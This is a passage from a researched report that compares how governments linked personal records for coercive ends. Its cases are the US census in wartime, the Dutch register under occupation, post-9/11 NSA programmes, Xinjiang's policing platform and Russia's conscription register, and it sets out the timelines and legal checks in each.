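The number of other lists is also unknown. Seltzer thought that a seven-day reply pointed to "a well-established path", but this is weak evidence on its own, since a list of 79 people is a small job. Other agencies did use section 1402 heavily. *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (Anderson and Seltzer, 2009) reports at least 31 requests from three war agencies between May and July 1942 alone. Almost all came from bodies that managed production and prices, and the business disclosures documented in the paper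 seem to have served mainly war planning and procurement. The paper also reports five later requests from law enforcement or surveillance agencies, including the FBI, but none of these requests concerned Japanese Americans.

Anderson and Seltzer's evidence came from the files of the Commerce Department's chief clerk, because they could find no such papers in the Census Bureau's own archive. Kincannon (2009), in *Comment on Article by Anderson and Seltzer*, objected that they had treated disorderly record-keeping as a sign of conspiracy. He may be right about motives, but the gap in the Bureau's archive means that 79 is a minimum, and the true number of people named could be much larger.

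### The denials, and Title 13

*The Myth of Census Confidentiality* describes how the Bureau advertised its supposed refusal to give the War Department names in 1942, starting with the 1960 census. A 1988 Bureau publication repeated that the department "could not obtain their names and addresses". In March 2000 Prewitt apologised for the neighbourhood figures and admitted that the Bureau had at times obscured its role, but he left open whether it had released names. When Anderson and Seltzer presented the 1943 memos in 2007, Prewitt called the evidence convincing.

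The 1988 statement was about the West Coast, and nobody has found a list of names from there. The statement was still misleading, because the army had not needed such a list.

Congress repealed section 1402 on 31 March 1947 as part of a general end to wartime controls. The repealing act's stated aims were a free economy and full production, not privacy. The 1929 rules applied again, and in 1954 they became the basis of Title 13 of the U.S. Code. After the Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that the law did not protect a company's own copies of its census forms, Congress extended the protection to them. In 1976 Congress removed most of the remaining language that allowed the release of individual records (Anderson, 2022, *The Missing History of the Disclosure of Individual Responses*). The Supreme Court held in 1982 that even address lists were confidential.

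Title 13 has also protected census forms under pressure. In August 1980 four FBI agents arrived at a census office in Colorado Springs with a warrant to seize completed forms in a payroll fraud case. An employee told them that the warrant did not override Title 13 and alerted her superiors. Barabba, then the census director, reached the head of the FBI, and the two agreed that the forms would stay with the Census Bureau. The forms were kept in a room with two locks. The FBI held one key and a census official the other, and only census staff could go in.

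The law still does not generally bar the Bureau from releasing counts for small areas. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bureau gave counts of Arab Americans by postcode to the Department of Homeland Security. Congress could also suspend Title 13 during a war, as it did with the 1929 law.

### The Dutch register and the occupation

A census goes out of date as people move, and the one behind the 1943 list was more than three years old. A population register avoids this problem by recording each move. Early in the war, Capt and Dedrick backed a proposal for one in the United States, but it failed. The Netherlands already had one. In 1938 H. W. Methorst, the head of the Dutch statistics office, described a system that would follow each person "from cradle to grave" and help with municipal administration and social research. Municipalities kept a card for every resident that included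 their religion.

Germany invaded the Netherlands on 10 May 1940. Jacobus Lentz, who ran the national inspectorate of population registers, stayed in his post and designed an identity card with a photograph and a fingerprint. The Dutch government had rejected a compulsory card before the invasion, but the occupiers accepted Lentz's, and municipalities began issuing it in 1941. In The Hague, Lentz's office kept a matching record for each card, so police could detect forgeries that an officer in the street would have missed.

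On 10 January 1941 the occupiers ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register with their municipality, and about 160,000 people did. They declared their own ancestry, much as Japanese Americans later reported to the army, but many must have known that the town hall already had their religion on file. Lentz used the returns to build a register of Jews, and he made another of Roma and Sinti. The writer Edwin Black has described how Lentz's office put data on punched cards, which machines could sort by place, age or occupation. Amsterdam's statistics office drew a map, dated May 1941, with one dot for every ten Jews.

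The first summonses for deportation went out in July 1942. Eight months later, on 27 March 1943, members of the resistance dressed as policemen talked their way into the Amsterdam registry and set off explosives, destroying perhaps 15 percent of the records. The Germans shot twelve of those involved. The attack probably helped some people in hiding, but the Germans had already deported tens of thousands of people, and other offices held copies of much of the data.

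### How much did the register matter?

According to Seltzer and Anderson, 73 percent of Jews in the Netherlands died, compared with 40 percent in Belgium and 25 percent in France. They argue that the population register and identity cards played an important part in the Dutch death rate. The German commissioner for administration and justice in the Netherlands stressed the system's importance in September 1941, as the British historian Bob Moore did much later.

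Seltzer and Anderson's best evidence is that Jewish refugees in the Netherlands, from Germany and elsewhere, died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, although the refugees had fewer friends and less money. They think the best explanation is that more of the refugees avoided registration. The refugees may also have died at a lower rate because they had seen Nazi rule and had more reason to hide, or because some of the Germans among them held posts in the transit camp at Westerbork that delayed their deportation.

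The comparison between countries is weaker, because all three had lists. Belgium had long kept municipal population registers, and the Germans ordered Jews there to register in October 1940. In Paris, the police built a card index from a census of Jews that autumn. They used it for the mass arrests of July 1942, when they had about 27,000 names and arrested about 13,000 people. The list gave police the right addresses, but many of the people on it had fled after warnings.

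Other historians look at what happened after the lists existed. Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller, who compared the three countries, stress that the German police had more freedom to act in the Netherlands and ran the trains with fewer interruptions, while large networks for hiding people formed only in 1943. Marnix Croes found that survival varied widely from one Dutch municipality to another. The registration system can't explain those differences because it was the same throughout the country. Croes points to how hard the local German police hunted for people in hiding.

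The register probably raised the Dutch death toll by making it harder to go unlisted or to live under a false name. It cannot account for the whole gap between 73 and 25 percent, and no one has been able to measure how much it contributed. Good registers did the most harm where the police were free to use them and the people listed had nowhere to go.

### Records that outlast the government that made them

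Methorst had built his system to run towns and study society, and nothing suggests that he foresaw how the occupier would use it. Purpose limitation gave no protection once the occupier could change the purpose by decree. The officials' cooperation also mattered. Seltzer and Anderson conclude from the cases they studied, which they admit may not be typical, that careerism and professional zeal explain more of this cooperation than ideology and fear do. Lentz, for example, was proud of the system he was improving.

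After the war the Dutch removed religion from the register and the census, and they have deliberately kept the register decentralised. Seltzer and Anderson regard not collecting such data as the ultimate safeguard, but minority groups often want governments to count them because the figures help to prove discrimination. It is also hard to predict which facts will become dangerous, since some regimes have persecuted people for living in cities or for being educated.

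Afghanistan is a recent example. The United States and its allies paid for databases of fingerprints, iris scans and photographs to identify insurgents and to stop commanders from drawing pay for soldiers who did not exist. The Taliban took over much of this data when they captured Kabul in August 2021. MIT Technology Review reported that one payroll system held about half a million records on soldiers and police, including details of their relatives. Human Rights Watch later collected accounts of Taliban officials scanning people's irises and fingerprints, but it is still unclear how often they have found someone through the inherited databases.

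### The six dates

The two American uses of the census need separate columns, because they rested on different law.

| Date | US neighbourhood counts | US list of names | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 7 December 1941: Pearl Harbor | 7 December 1941: Pearl Harbor | 10 May 1940: German invasion |
| Legal authority | No new law needed | 27 March 1942: Second War Powers Act | 10 January 1941: registration order |
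| Access | 9 December 1941: first special figures | 11 August 1943: the Bureau delivers the list | May 1940: the occupiers gain control of the register |
| Linkage | Spring 1942: residents report to the army | None needed: the census form held name and race | 1941: Lentz builds the register of Jews |
| First use | 24 March 1942: first exclusion order | Unknown | July 1942: summonses for deportation |
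| First effective check | None during the removal | 31 March 1947: repeal of section 1402 | None before liberation in May 1945 |

The American army went from trigger to first use in 107 days. The occupiers of the Netherlands took more than two years, although they had better records and the special register was ready long before the first summons. The delay was mostly because Berlin did not order mass deportations from western Europe until the summer of 1942.

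## The United States after 11 September 2001

Congress took 110 days after Pearl Harbor to open the census files. Twenty-three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush let the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, collect data on Americans' calls and emails without a court order. He did not ask Congress. Congress soon weakened a legal barrier between intelligence agents and prosecutors, and the Pentagon began to design a system for searching public and private records together. The search system lost its funding in 2003 and the bulk collection of phone records ended in 2015, but the legal barrier was never restored.

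### Stellar Wind

Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), the government generally needs an order from a special court to intercept communications on a wire inside the United States. The NSA thought this process was too slow. According to a working draft by the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2009), the average wait between a request and the first data was four to six weeks, or a day to a day and a half in an emergency. In 1999 the NSA had proposed tracing terrorists' contacts through American phone numbers that its analysts would not see, but the Justice Department told it that FISA did not permit this.

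After the attacks, Vice President Dick Cheney asked whether the NSA could do more. Its director, Michael Hayden, replied that it could not under existing law, and described what would be useful and feasible with wider powers. Cheney's counsel, David Addington, used Hayden's answer to draft an order, which President Bush signed on 4 October 2001. The order lasted 30 days, but Bush kept renewing it. The resulting programme, code-named Stellar Wind, collected the content of phone calls and internet messages, along with their metadata, which shows who contacted whom and when. The NSA collected metadata in bulk, but to collect content it needed grounds to connect one party with terrorism or Afghanistan.

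Two phone companies began sending the NSA the content of international calls on 6 October, ten days before Hayden sent them a formal letter asking for help. One began supplying call records in November and the other in February 2002. These were ordinary business records covering every call on the companies' long-distance and international networks, and the NSA stored them in a central database.

The data needed little matching, because a phone number serves as an identity number. Analysts took a suspect's number, listed every number in contact with it, and then listed every number in contact with those. If each number had 100 contacts, these two steps would yield up to 10,000 numbers. The NSA sent the ones that looked suspicious to the FBI and the CIA as leads.

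Companies could choose whether to take part, and some refused. The NSA asked one company for call records to help protect the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City. The company's chief executive agreed, but its top lawyer eventually decided against providing them. An internet company also refused because it feared lawsuits. These refusals made little difference, since three willing companies gave the NSA access to about 81 percent of international calls into and out of the country.

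### The legal theory and the revolt of 2004

Attorney General John Ashcroft approved the first order on the day he learned of the programme. The legal opinion supporting it came four weeks later, on 2 November. Its author was John Yoo, the only lawyer who knew about Stellar Wind in the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that interprets the law for the president. The Inspectors General's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), a joint review by the watchdogs of five agencies, sets out his argument:

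- The Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief, which includes the power to gather intelligence to defend the country.
- Congress cannot take that power away, so FISA can only offer the president a "safe harbor", an optional way to be sure that surveillance is legal.
- The remaining limit is the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. These searches were reasonable because no government interest is more compelling than national security.

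Yoo's legal opinion left out a section of FISA that allows surveillance without a court order for 15 days after Congress declares war. That section is strong evidence that Congress had considered wartime and meant the law to apply then. Yoo also ignored the Supreme Court's 1952 decision that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War, a leading case on the limits of presidential power. He described some of the NSA's activities inaccurately, so his opinion could not justify them. The NSA's lawyers could not check the opinion because Addington refused to give it to them.

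Yoo left in May 2003, and two other Justice Department lawyers, Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith, reviewed his work. They found a better legal argument for most of the programme. A week after the attacks, Congress had authorised military force against those responsible, and the two lawyers read this as including the power to intercept the enemy's communications. They could not justify the bulk collection of internet metadata this way.

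Bush's order was due to expire on 11 March 2004. Ashcroft was in intensive care, and his deputy, James Comey, refused to approve a renewal unless the White House changed the programme. Cheney warned Comey that he was risking thousands of lives. On the evening of 10 March, two of Bush's senior aides took the order to Ashcroft's hospital room. Ashcroft repeated the legal objections and told them that Comey was now in charge. Bush renewed the order the next morning with the White House counsel's approval instead. Comey, Goldsmith and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, drafted resignation letters. Within a week Bush backed down, and the NSA stopped collecting internet metadata in bulk on 26 March.

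This was the first effective check on Stellar Wind. It came from officials inside the government, nearly two and a half years after the program began, and lasted 110 days. On 14 July the surveillance court's chief judge signed an order that restored essentially the same power, but specified which data links the NSA could use and limited how many people could see the data.

### The disclosures of 2005 and 2013

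In December 2005 the *New York Times* revealed that the NSA was intercepting international calls without court orders. President Bush confirmed that part of the programme but not the collection of phone records. One phone company then told the NSA that it would rather be compelled to hand over its records than do so at the president's request. In May 2006 the surveillance court issued an order for the records under section 215 of the PATRIOT Act, a 2001 law described below. Section 215 allowed the FBI to demand business records for terrorism investigations. The NSA's collection continued without a day's interruption. *USA Today* reported on the phone database that same month, but officials would not confirm that it existed.

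In January 2007, court orders replaced Bush's orders as the basis for intercepting content. The number of foreign phone numbers and email addresses under surveillance fell from 11,000 to 3,000, and the NSA found the paperwork unworkable. Congress passed a temporary fix that August, and in July 2008 it passed the law that contains section 702, which lets the NSA target foreigners abroad through American companies. The court approves the general rules once a year, and the NSA doesn't need a separate order for each person. The first disclosure thus led Congress to legalize the surveillance and expand it. The Inspectors General concluded that the 2008 law gave the government even broader power to intercept international communications than Bush's orders had.

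The second disclosure had a different result. In June 2013 the *Guardian* published a secret order, leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that required the phone company Verizon to hand over all its call records. Phone customers now had proof that the programme covered them, which made it much easier to sue.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported on the phone programme in January 2014. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The records had not uncovered any unknown plots either. In seven years they had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a militant group in Somalia. The board thought that the FBI might have found him anyway. It concluded by three votes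 to two that section 215 did not authorise the programme and that the government should end it. The two dissenters wanted to keep it with more safeguards.

Officials argued that the records also helped show when a foreign plot had no American connection. The board accepted that this had some value, but not enough to justify collecting nearly everyone's call records. The Justice Department's inspector general had earlier examined Stellar Wind as a whole, including its interception of content, and found that it generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work. Mueller replied that he would not dismiss a programme just because few of its leads proved useful.

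In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that section 215 had never authorised the bulk collection of phone records. Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act on 2 June, and the NSA stopped the collection on 28 November. Under the new law the phone companies kept the records and answered court-approved queries, so a federated search replaced the central database. The NSA still received records it had no right to. It deleted three years' worth of records in 2018 and closed the system in early 2019. In 2020 another appeals court, ruling in the taxi driver's case, held that the bulk collection had been illegal but let his conviction stand.

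Section 702 remained in force after the phone programme ended. Under it, the NSA collects foreign targets' communications, including those with Americans, and the FBI can search them for information about Americans without a warrant. The FBI made 119,383 such searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

Section 702 lapsed for the first time on 12 June 2026, after a failed House vote (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*). The court had approved another year of surveillance in March 2026, and existing approvals remain valid until they expire (Congressional Research Service, 2026, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*), so surveillance can continue until 17 March 2027. By late November, leading Democrats on the intelligence committees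 were pushing for renewal before the new Congress meets, while opponents demanded major reforms such as a warrant rule (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

### The wall between intelligence and prosecution

To get a FISA order, the government must show that the target is probably an agent of a foreign power, whereas an ordinary criminal wiretap requires evidence of a crime. Prosecutors who lacked that evidence might be tempted to use FISA instead. To prevent this, courts allowed FISA surveillance only if the main purpose was intelligence, and in 1995 the Justice Department set rules for contacts between FBI intelligence agents and prosecutors. People called the resulting separation "the wall".

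The 1995 rules allowed a good deal of sharing, but in practice the office that prepared FISA applications came to control it. The surveillance court also grew stricter after learning that the FBI had made errors in dozens of applications, and it barred one FBI supervisor from appearing before it. Many agents concluded that it was safest to share nothing, even with colleagues in the same squad.

The PATRIOT Act became law on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks. It let the government use FISA when intelligence was "a significant purpose" of the surveillance, even if the main purpose was a prosecution. It also let criminal investigators give intelligence agencies material from wiretaps and grand juries. In May 2002 the surveillance court tried to keep part of the wall between intelligence and criminal investigations by forbidding prosecutors to direct FISA surveillance. The government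 appealed to a special review court, which had existed since 1978 but had never heard a case. On 18 November 2002 the review court ruled for the government and found that FISA had never required the wall.

The 9/11 Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the attacks, made the strongest case for sharing information in its 2004 report. In January 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, had a US visa. By March it knew that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. It put neither man on a watchlist until late August 2001, although both had settled in San Diego under their own names and Hazmi was listed in the phone book.

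The FBI did not begin looking for Mihdhar until August 2001. An agent investigating al-Qaeda's bombing of the warship USS *Cole* asked to join the search, but an FBI analyst told him that the wall kept criminal investigators out. He replied by email that "someday someone will die". The FBI gave the job to one inexperienced intelligence agent and marked it as routine. Thirteen days after the email, Mihdhar and Hazmi helped to hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon, killing 184 people besides the hijackers.

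The Commission thought that the FBI might have found the two men with more people and a different approach. The FBI could then have held them over immigration violations or as witnesses in the *Cole* case, and their detention alone might have derailed the plot. An FBI agent in Phoenix had also warned about extremists at flight schools, and agents in Minnesota had arrested a suspicious student pilot, Zacarias Moussaoui. Nobody put these facts together. The Commission argued that sharing only with people who "need to know" assumes that someone can tell in advance who will need the information, which is also a serious objection to purpose limitation.

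Much of the reply comes from the Commission's own findings. No law stopped the CIA from telling the FBI about Mihdhar's visa in January 2000. In August 2001 the analyst misunderstood the rules, which would have let the *Cole* agent join the search, and the NSA had already cleared its information for him to use. On this view, better training and clearer rules would have been enough, and Congress did not need to change the law.

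Still, a rule can do as much damage as a ban if trained staff keep misreading it and fear punishment for breaking it. The Commission made a convincing case for removing obstacles to sharing leads about known suspects, but that case gives weaker support for collecting everyone's records. Hayden told the Senate in 2006 that Stellar Wind would almost certainly have found Mihdhar and Hazmi before the attacks. The oversight board later answered that the government already had enough information to find them and had failed to share it.

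The Commission proposed that agencies keep their own databases, rather than merge them into one store, and make them searchable across agency lines, with controls on who could see what. It also recommended a board to protect civil liberties, and that board later condemned the phone programme.

### Total Information Awareness

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set up an office under John Poindexter in January 2002 to develop a much more ambitious search. Teams of experts would imagine how terrorists might carry out an attack and list the transactions they would need, such as visa applications, flights, rentals and chemical purchases. Software would then look for those combinations in real records. DARPA's plans covered financial, medical, travel, housing, education and communications data held by governments and companies.

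Poindexter's office also paid for research into privacy. One project would have put a device between the analysts and each data holding to hide people's names and log every query. An analyst would have needed further authority to see a name. If it had worked, the device would have made a federated search much safer, although somebody would still have had to decide when to reveal the names.

DARPA described much of this openly, but few people noticed until the *New York Times* reported on it on 9 November 2002. The public reaction was fierce, partly because Poindexter had been a central figure in the Iran-Contra scandal of the 1980s. The Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, warned senators that even a small error rate would lead the system to flag many innocent people.

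In February 2003 Congress barred the use of DARPA's Total Information Awareness system on Americans without congressional approval. DARPA renamed the programme Terrorism Information Awareness that May, but on 30 September Bush signed a defence budget that ended its funding. DARPA maintained that it had tested the system only with invented data and intelligence that agencies already held lawfully.

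The privacy research ended, but the same budget let work continue on tools for foreign intelligence, with the details in a classified annex. In *TIA Lives On* (2006), the journalist Shane Harris reported that two main parts had moved to a research office at NSA headquarters under the names Basketball and Topsail.

### Starting and stopping

| Date | Stellar Wind phone records | Removal of the wall | Total Information Awareness |
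|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 11 September 2001 | 11 September 2001 | 11 September 2001 |
| Legal authority | 4 October 2001: Bush's order | 26 October 2001: PATRIOT Act | None needed for research |
| Access | November 2001: first call records | 18 November 2002: review court lifts the remaining limits | No private records of Americans, according to DARPA |
| Linkage | Late 2001: analysts trace contacts | Varied by case | Tests only |
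| First use | Not public | Not public | None |
| First effective check | 28 November 2015: bulk collection stops | None | 30 September 2003: funding ends |

Total Information Awareness ended 325 days after the *New York Times* story. The phone programme lasted 14 years in all, including 906 days after the *Guardian* published the Verizon order. Poindexter's project was easier to stop because it was largely public, had no results to defend and needed money from Congress every year. Stellar Wind was already running when officials first briefed members of Congress about it, in secret, and told them that it saved lives. Hayden recalled that no member ever suggested he should stop. Congress made the removal of the wall permanent in 2006, so it did not need to be renewed after that.

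A president could try to act without Congress again. On 6 June 2026, six days before section 702 lapsed, two Republican committee chairmen asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have intelligence officials draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

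## Xinjiang's policing platform and Russia's conscription register

After 2001, American officials had to find a legal basis for joining records, and courts and Congress eventually undid some of their work. Police and armies in China and Russia face much weaker legal limits, so two of their systems show more clearly how long the engineering and administration take. In Xinjiang, the police had a contractor for their system in March 2016, and 15 months later they were detaining thousands of people based on its leads. In Russia, the lower house of parliament held its last two votes on a conscription register in a single day, but the first report of border guards stopping someone because of the register came almost two and a half years later.

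### How the Xinjiang platform worked

Xinjiang, in north-western China, is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. In May 2014, after the bombing of a market in Urumqi, the regional capital, the government began a "Strike Hard" campaign against terrorism. CETC, a state-owned military contractor, announced in March 2016 that it had won a contract to collate data on people's everyday behaviour and predict terrorism from unusual activity. According to Human Rights Watch's *China* (2018), the regional police began publishing procurement notices for the system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, in August 2016.

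The platform combined new surveillance data with existing records. It received data from cameras, some with facial recognition, and from devices that picked up the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. Checkpoints sent it identity-card numbers and number plates. According to official reports, it also drew on records of vehicle ownership, health, family planning, banking and legal matters.

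The police could link much of this data by national identity number, because the authorities had made people show their identity cards in many places before anyone ran the software. In July 2016 petrol stations began making drivers swipe their cards before filling up. Regional rules that took effect a month later required phone, internet, delivery and finance companies to register customers under their real names.

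Most of the detail about the platform comes from a phone app that officials used with it. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy in early 2018, had the Berlin security company Cure53 reverse-engineer it, and published the results in *China’s Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The researchers recovered the app's code and many of its screens, but without a password they could not see live data or any of the central system.

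Officials used the app to collect personal details, report anything suspicious and carry out "investigative missions" that the platform sent them. They entered a person's height, blood type, political affiliation, bank account, car and relatives, and noted whether the person used any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp. In some situations they also had to choose from 36 types of person, including unofficial imams, people with more children than the law allowed, people who had stopped using a smartphone and people who seldom used their front door.

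Much of the flagging seems to have followed simple rules. For example, if someone other than the registered owner bought petrol for a car, the platform prompted an officer to find out why. If a household used an unusual amount of electricity, an officer received the dates and meter readings, visited the home and picked a reason from a menu that included renovation, new appliances and "no explanation". The officer then decided whether the police should investigate further. Human Rights Watch could not establish whether the central system also used more advanced analysis.

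Checkpoints caught people whom the platform had already flagged. Machines recognised them by card, face or phone, and the app's code lists three responses: collect information, hold the person for questioning, or make an immediate arrest. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim moved around freely for a week after several weeks in detention. Then an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. The police told him the list changed every day and that he should stay away from public places.

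### One week in June 2017

Leaked bulletins from the regional Party command in charge of the crackdown show that the platform was used on a mass scale. *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 2*, dated 16 June 2017, reports that a search had found 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas. *Bulletin No. 9*, dated 21 June, lists 4,122 people who had used one identity card to open and close an account at least three times.

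*Bulletin No. 14* (2017) reports that the platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons" in the four prefectures of southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June.

| Outcome, 19–25 June 2017 | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
| Preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminal detention | 706 | 3% |
| No outcome given | 419 | 2% |

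"Education and training" meant the camps where the government held people without charge or trial. The Irish Times' *China Cables* concluded that officials thought almost everyone the platform flagged was worth detaining. The table supports this, since 90 percent of those flagged were either in custody or on the list of people officials had not yet managed to detain. Officials were supposed to verify each case first, but they can't have cleared many people. Some subtotals in the English translation don't add up, but the errors are too small to affect these conclusions.

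Bad data slowed the officials down. The bulletin lists people who had moved away, phones that weren't in the user's real name, people carrying someone else's identity card, and dead people whose documents were still in use. The Party command called people who were hard to check "risks within risks" and ordered local officials to track them down, where a careful agency might have treated these cases as likely false matches.

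The mass detentions began before the platform was ready. Human Rights Watch estimates that the authorities began sending people to the camps around April 2016, four months before the first procurement notices for the platform.

### The work that officials did by hand

The platform needed a lot of labour. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials from government offices, state companies and public institutions to visit and question households. Officials might visit families they distrusted every day, and others every two months. They typed the answers into phone apps, then had to go back out to check what the platform had flagged, on the same day if possible. One official said that colleagues had worked until their eyes were red. The app also scored officials on the tasks they completed, and those who fell short risked being treated as disloyal.

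The app's menus suggest that little could be determined automatically from the platform's data. When a person's phone, car or identity card disappeared from the records, an officer had to find out why. One of the possible answers was that the person had left Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch reasons that the platform would already have had this information if it had been connected to police systems elsewhere in China. The menu for missing identity cards also included "criminal detention" and "political education", so the platform seems to have lacked reliable lists even of people the government itself had locked up.

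### The Chinese government's account

The Chinese government says that mass surveillance in Xinjiang protects the public from terrorism, separatism and extremism, and that its systems target terrorists with precision. In a March 2019 white paper, it reported arresting nearly 13,000 terrorists in the region since 2014. The police have also credited the platform with catching a petty thief and someone involved in illegal financial dealings. When newspapers published the leaked bulletins in 2019, the Chinese embassy in London called them fabrications.

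The region had suffered deadly attacks, and a few of the app's categories concern violence, such as the families of people who had blown themselves up. Human Rights Watch nevertheless concludes that countering real terrorism was not a central goal, because most of the behaviour the platform looked for had no clear connection with it. The bulletin's figures support this conclusion. The platform flagged almost twice as many people in four prefectures in one week as the government says it arrested for terrorism in the whole region in about five years.

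Many of these practices also appear to break Chinese law, which requires a warrant to search a suspect and sets no limit on how long a citizen may stay abroad. China had no independent court that could enforce that law against the police.

### Russia's law of April 2023

In September 2022 President Putin mobilised about 300,000 reservists for the war in Ukraine, and draft offices had to find them using very poor records. Sergey Krivenko, chairman of a Russian human-rights group, told Novaya Gazeta Europe (2022) that conscripts' personal files were still only on paper and that the few databases had not been updated for years. A man who ignored a mobilisation summons risked at most a fine of 3,000 roubles, according to Meduza's *Putin dismisses talk of another mobilization as ‘nonsense’* (2026). Putin ordered the government to build a single register.

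The Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed the law on 11 April 2023, and Putin signed it three days later. An electronic summons now takes legal effect once it reaches a man's account on the government's services website, even if he never opens it. According to ThePrint, an Indian news site, if delivery fails, the summons counts as served seven days after it appears in the register. A man who then fails to report cannot leave the country until he does.

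Lawyers in Meduza's *Russia has shifted to a year-round conscription system* (2026) describe a stricter practice, in which the travel ban begins as soon as any notice appears in the register, even one that only asks a man to update his details. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, reports in *Russia Automatically Bans Men From Leaving Country After Missing Military Enlistment Summons* that more penalties follow about 20 days after a man misses an appointment. He can then no longer register a business or property or become officially self-employed, and he faces limits on driving and on registering a vehicle.

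To do all this, the register needs data from much of the Russian state. *Electronic military register*, a page by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), lists the data: addresses, marital status, education, employment, health, property, taxes, pensions, police records and court history. Artem Klyga, a lawyer who advises conscripts, told the agency that by July 2025 draft offices were requesting data on a large scale from hospitals, educational institutions and the Interior Ministry. The register also has to send information out, because a ban has no effect until border guards, property registrars and licensing offices are notified of it.

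### From the law to a working register

IStories' *What We Learned from a Hacker Attack on the Russian Military Registry* (2025) gives the best account of how the register was built. It draws on more than 100 gigabytes of documents that hackers took from Mikord, a software company in Kazan. Developers were testing parts of the register by July 2023, three months after the law. In February 2024 the government made the telecoms company Rostelecom the sole contractor, and Mikord joined as a subcontractor. That spring a government research centre tested the register, rated its usability poor and refused to approve it for operation.

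The government planned to open the summons website nationwide on 1 November 2024, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Test Launches Military Summons Website* (2024). It first ran a trial in the regions of Ryazan, Mari El and Sakhalin. During the trial, journalists found that anyone could see the personal details of people in the system, and the government moved the launch to January 2025, as Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Moscow conscripts issued notices barring them from leaving the country* (2024) reports. It missed that date too, and a notice saying that the register was only on trial in three regions stayed up until May 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Army Fully Launches Digital Call-Up System* (2025).

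Militarnyi's *Russians Eligible for Military Service Are Being Blocked From Traveling Abroad* reports that men began to receive electronic summonses in August 2025. The first known refusal at the border came to light on 11 September 2025, 881 days after Putin signed the law. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Blocks First Citizen From Leaving Country* describes a 28-year-old man who had seen the ban on his account but had a holiday booked. He went to the airport to find out whether the ban was enforced, and was not allowed to leave.

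The Defence Ministry said that Russia's conscription register had "proved its effectiveness" in the autumn draft, according to Free Russia Forum's *Record Number of Russians Conscripted into the Army in Nine Years* (2025). But Klyga said in late December that most men with a summons could still leave the country without trouble, according to Meduza's *Russia’s conscription system will become year-round starting January 1* (2025). Lawyers began only in March 2026 to hear from more men whom officials had refused a driving licence or a property transfer.

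The travel ban was still unreliable in the summer of 2026. Between 18 and 31 August, 73 conscripts who had tried to leave Russia contacted Get Lost, a group that helps men avoid service. Fifty had got out and 23 had not, according to Pressorg24's *В России начали ограничивать выезд запасников за границу по решениям военкоматов* (2026). These men are not a random sample, so the share of all conscripts trying to leave who succeed could be quite different.

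The same report describes a 24-year-old reservist who had answered a summons in November 2025. But the register recorded that he had not appeared, and border guards in Krasnodar stopped him from flying abroad. He had seen no ban in the register before he travelled.

Official accounts of the register's purpose also conflict. Yulia Levitskaya, who supervised the project for the government, told IStories that it was a peacetime civil matter and had nothing to do with war. But in May 2024 she had asked the developers to show the defence minister how many people he could mobilise. The August 2024 specification allows for an unlimited number of mobilisation notices to men aged 18 to 70 and women aged 18 to 50.

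### Where the time went

| Date | Xinjiang platform | Russian register |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | May 2014: Strike Hard campaign | September 2022: mobilisation |
| Legal authority | No specific law; contract announced in March 2016 | 14 April 2023: Putin signs the law |
| Access | By early 2017: counties train officials to use the app | By July 2025: large-scale transfers from other agencies |
| Linkage | By 16 June 2017: searches across several kinds of record | Not public |
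| First use | By 19–25 June 2017: mass detentions | August 2025: first electronic summonses |
| First effective check | None known | None known |

Poor data probably slowed Russia considerably, since the draft offices began with paper files and were still requesting records from hospitals two years after the law. Xinjiang also had poor data, but the authorities sent officials to people's doors to fill the gaps and were willing to detain people on weak evidence. The Russian register was supposed to issue valid summonses and bans automatically, which is harder with bad records.

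Competing demands from different agencies added to the work. The digital ministry formally ordered the register, the Defence Ministry was to use it, and Levitskaya made many of the decisions. The Defence Ministry insisted on a second search function for its minister's screen, although the register already had one. A Rostelecom executive said the "big bosses" thought the ordinary version was beneath them. Mikord was also building a module for the intelligence agencies. An earlier module it built for the civil registry let those agencies permanently delete a person's records. In Xinjiang, the police ran the platform and the regional Party leadership could order every other office to help, so there was probably less to negotiate.

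Russia was also short of skilled staff. One of the hackers said Mikord paid its employees the equivalent of $400 to $800 a month and made them work nights and weekends. An independent expert who read the code for IStories found it mediocre and poorly tested. The firm also never delivered an AI tool that the FSB, Russia's security service, wanted for its intelligence work, according to OCCRP's *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media*. The digital ministry blamed the delays partly on strict security requirements, but the developers ignored those requirements and sent each other passwords in chat messages.

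None of this evidence shows how many of the 881 days were due to each problem. The leak came from a software company, so it reveals more about bad code than about hospitals that were slow to send their files. AI might have shortened the programming, but the hospitals would still have had to hand over the records.

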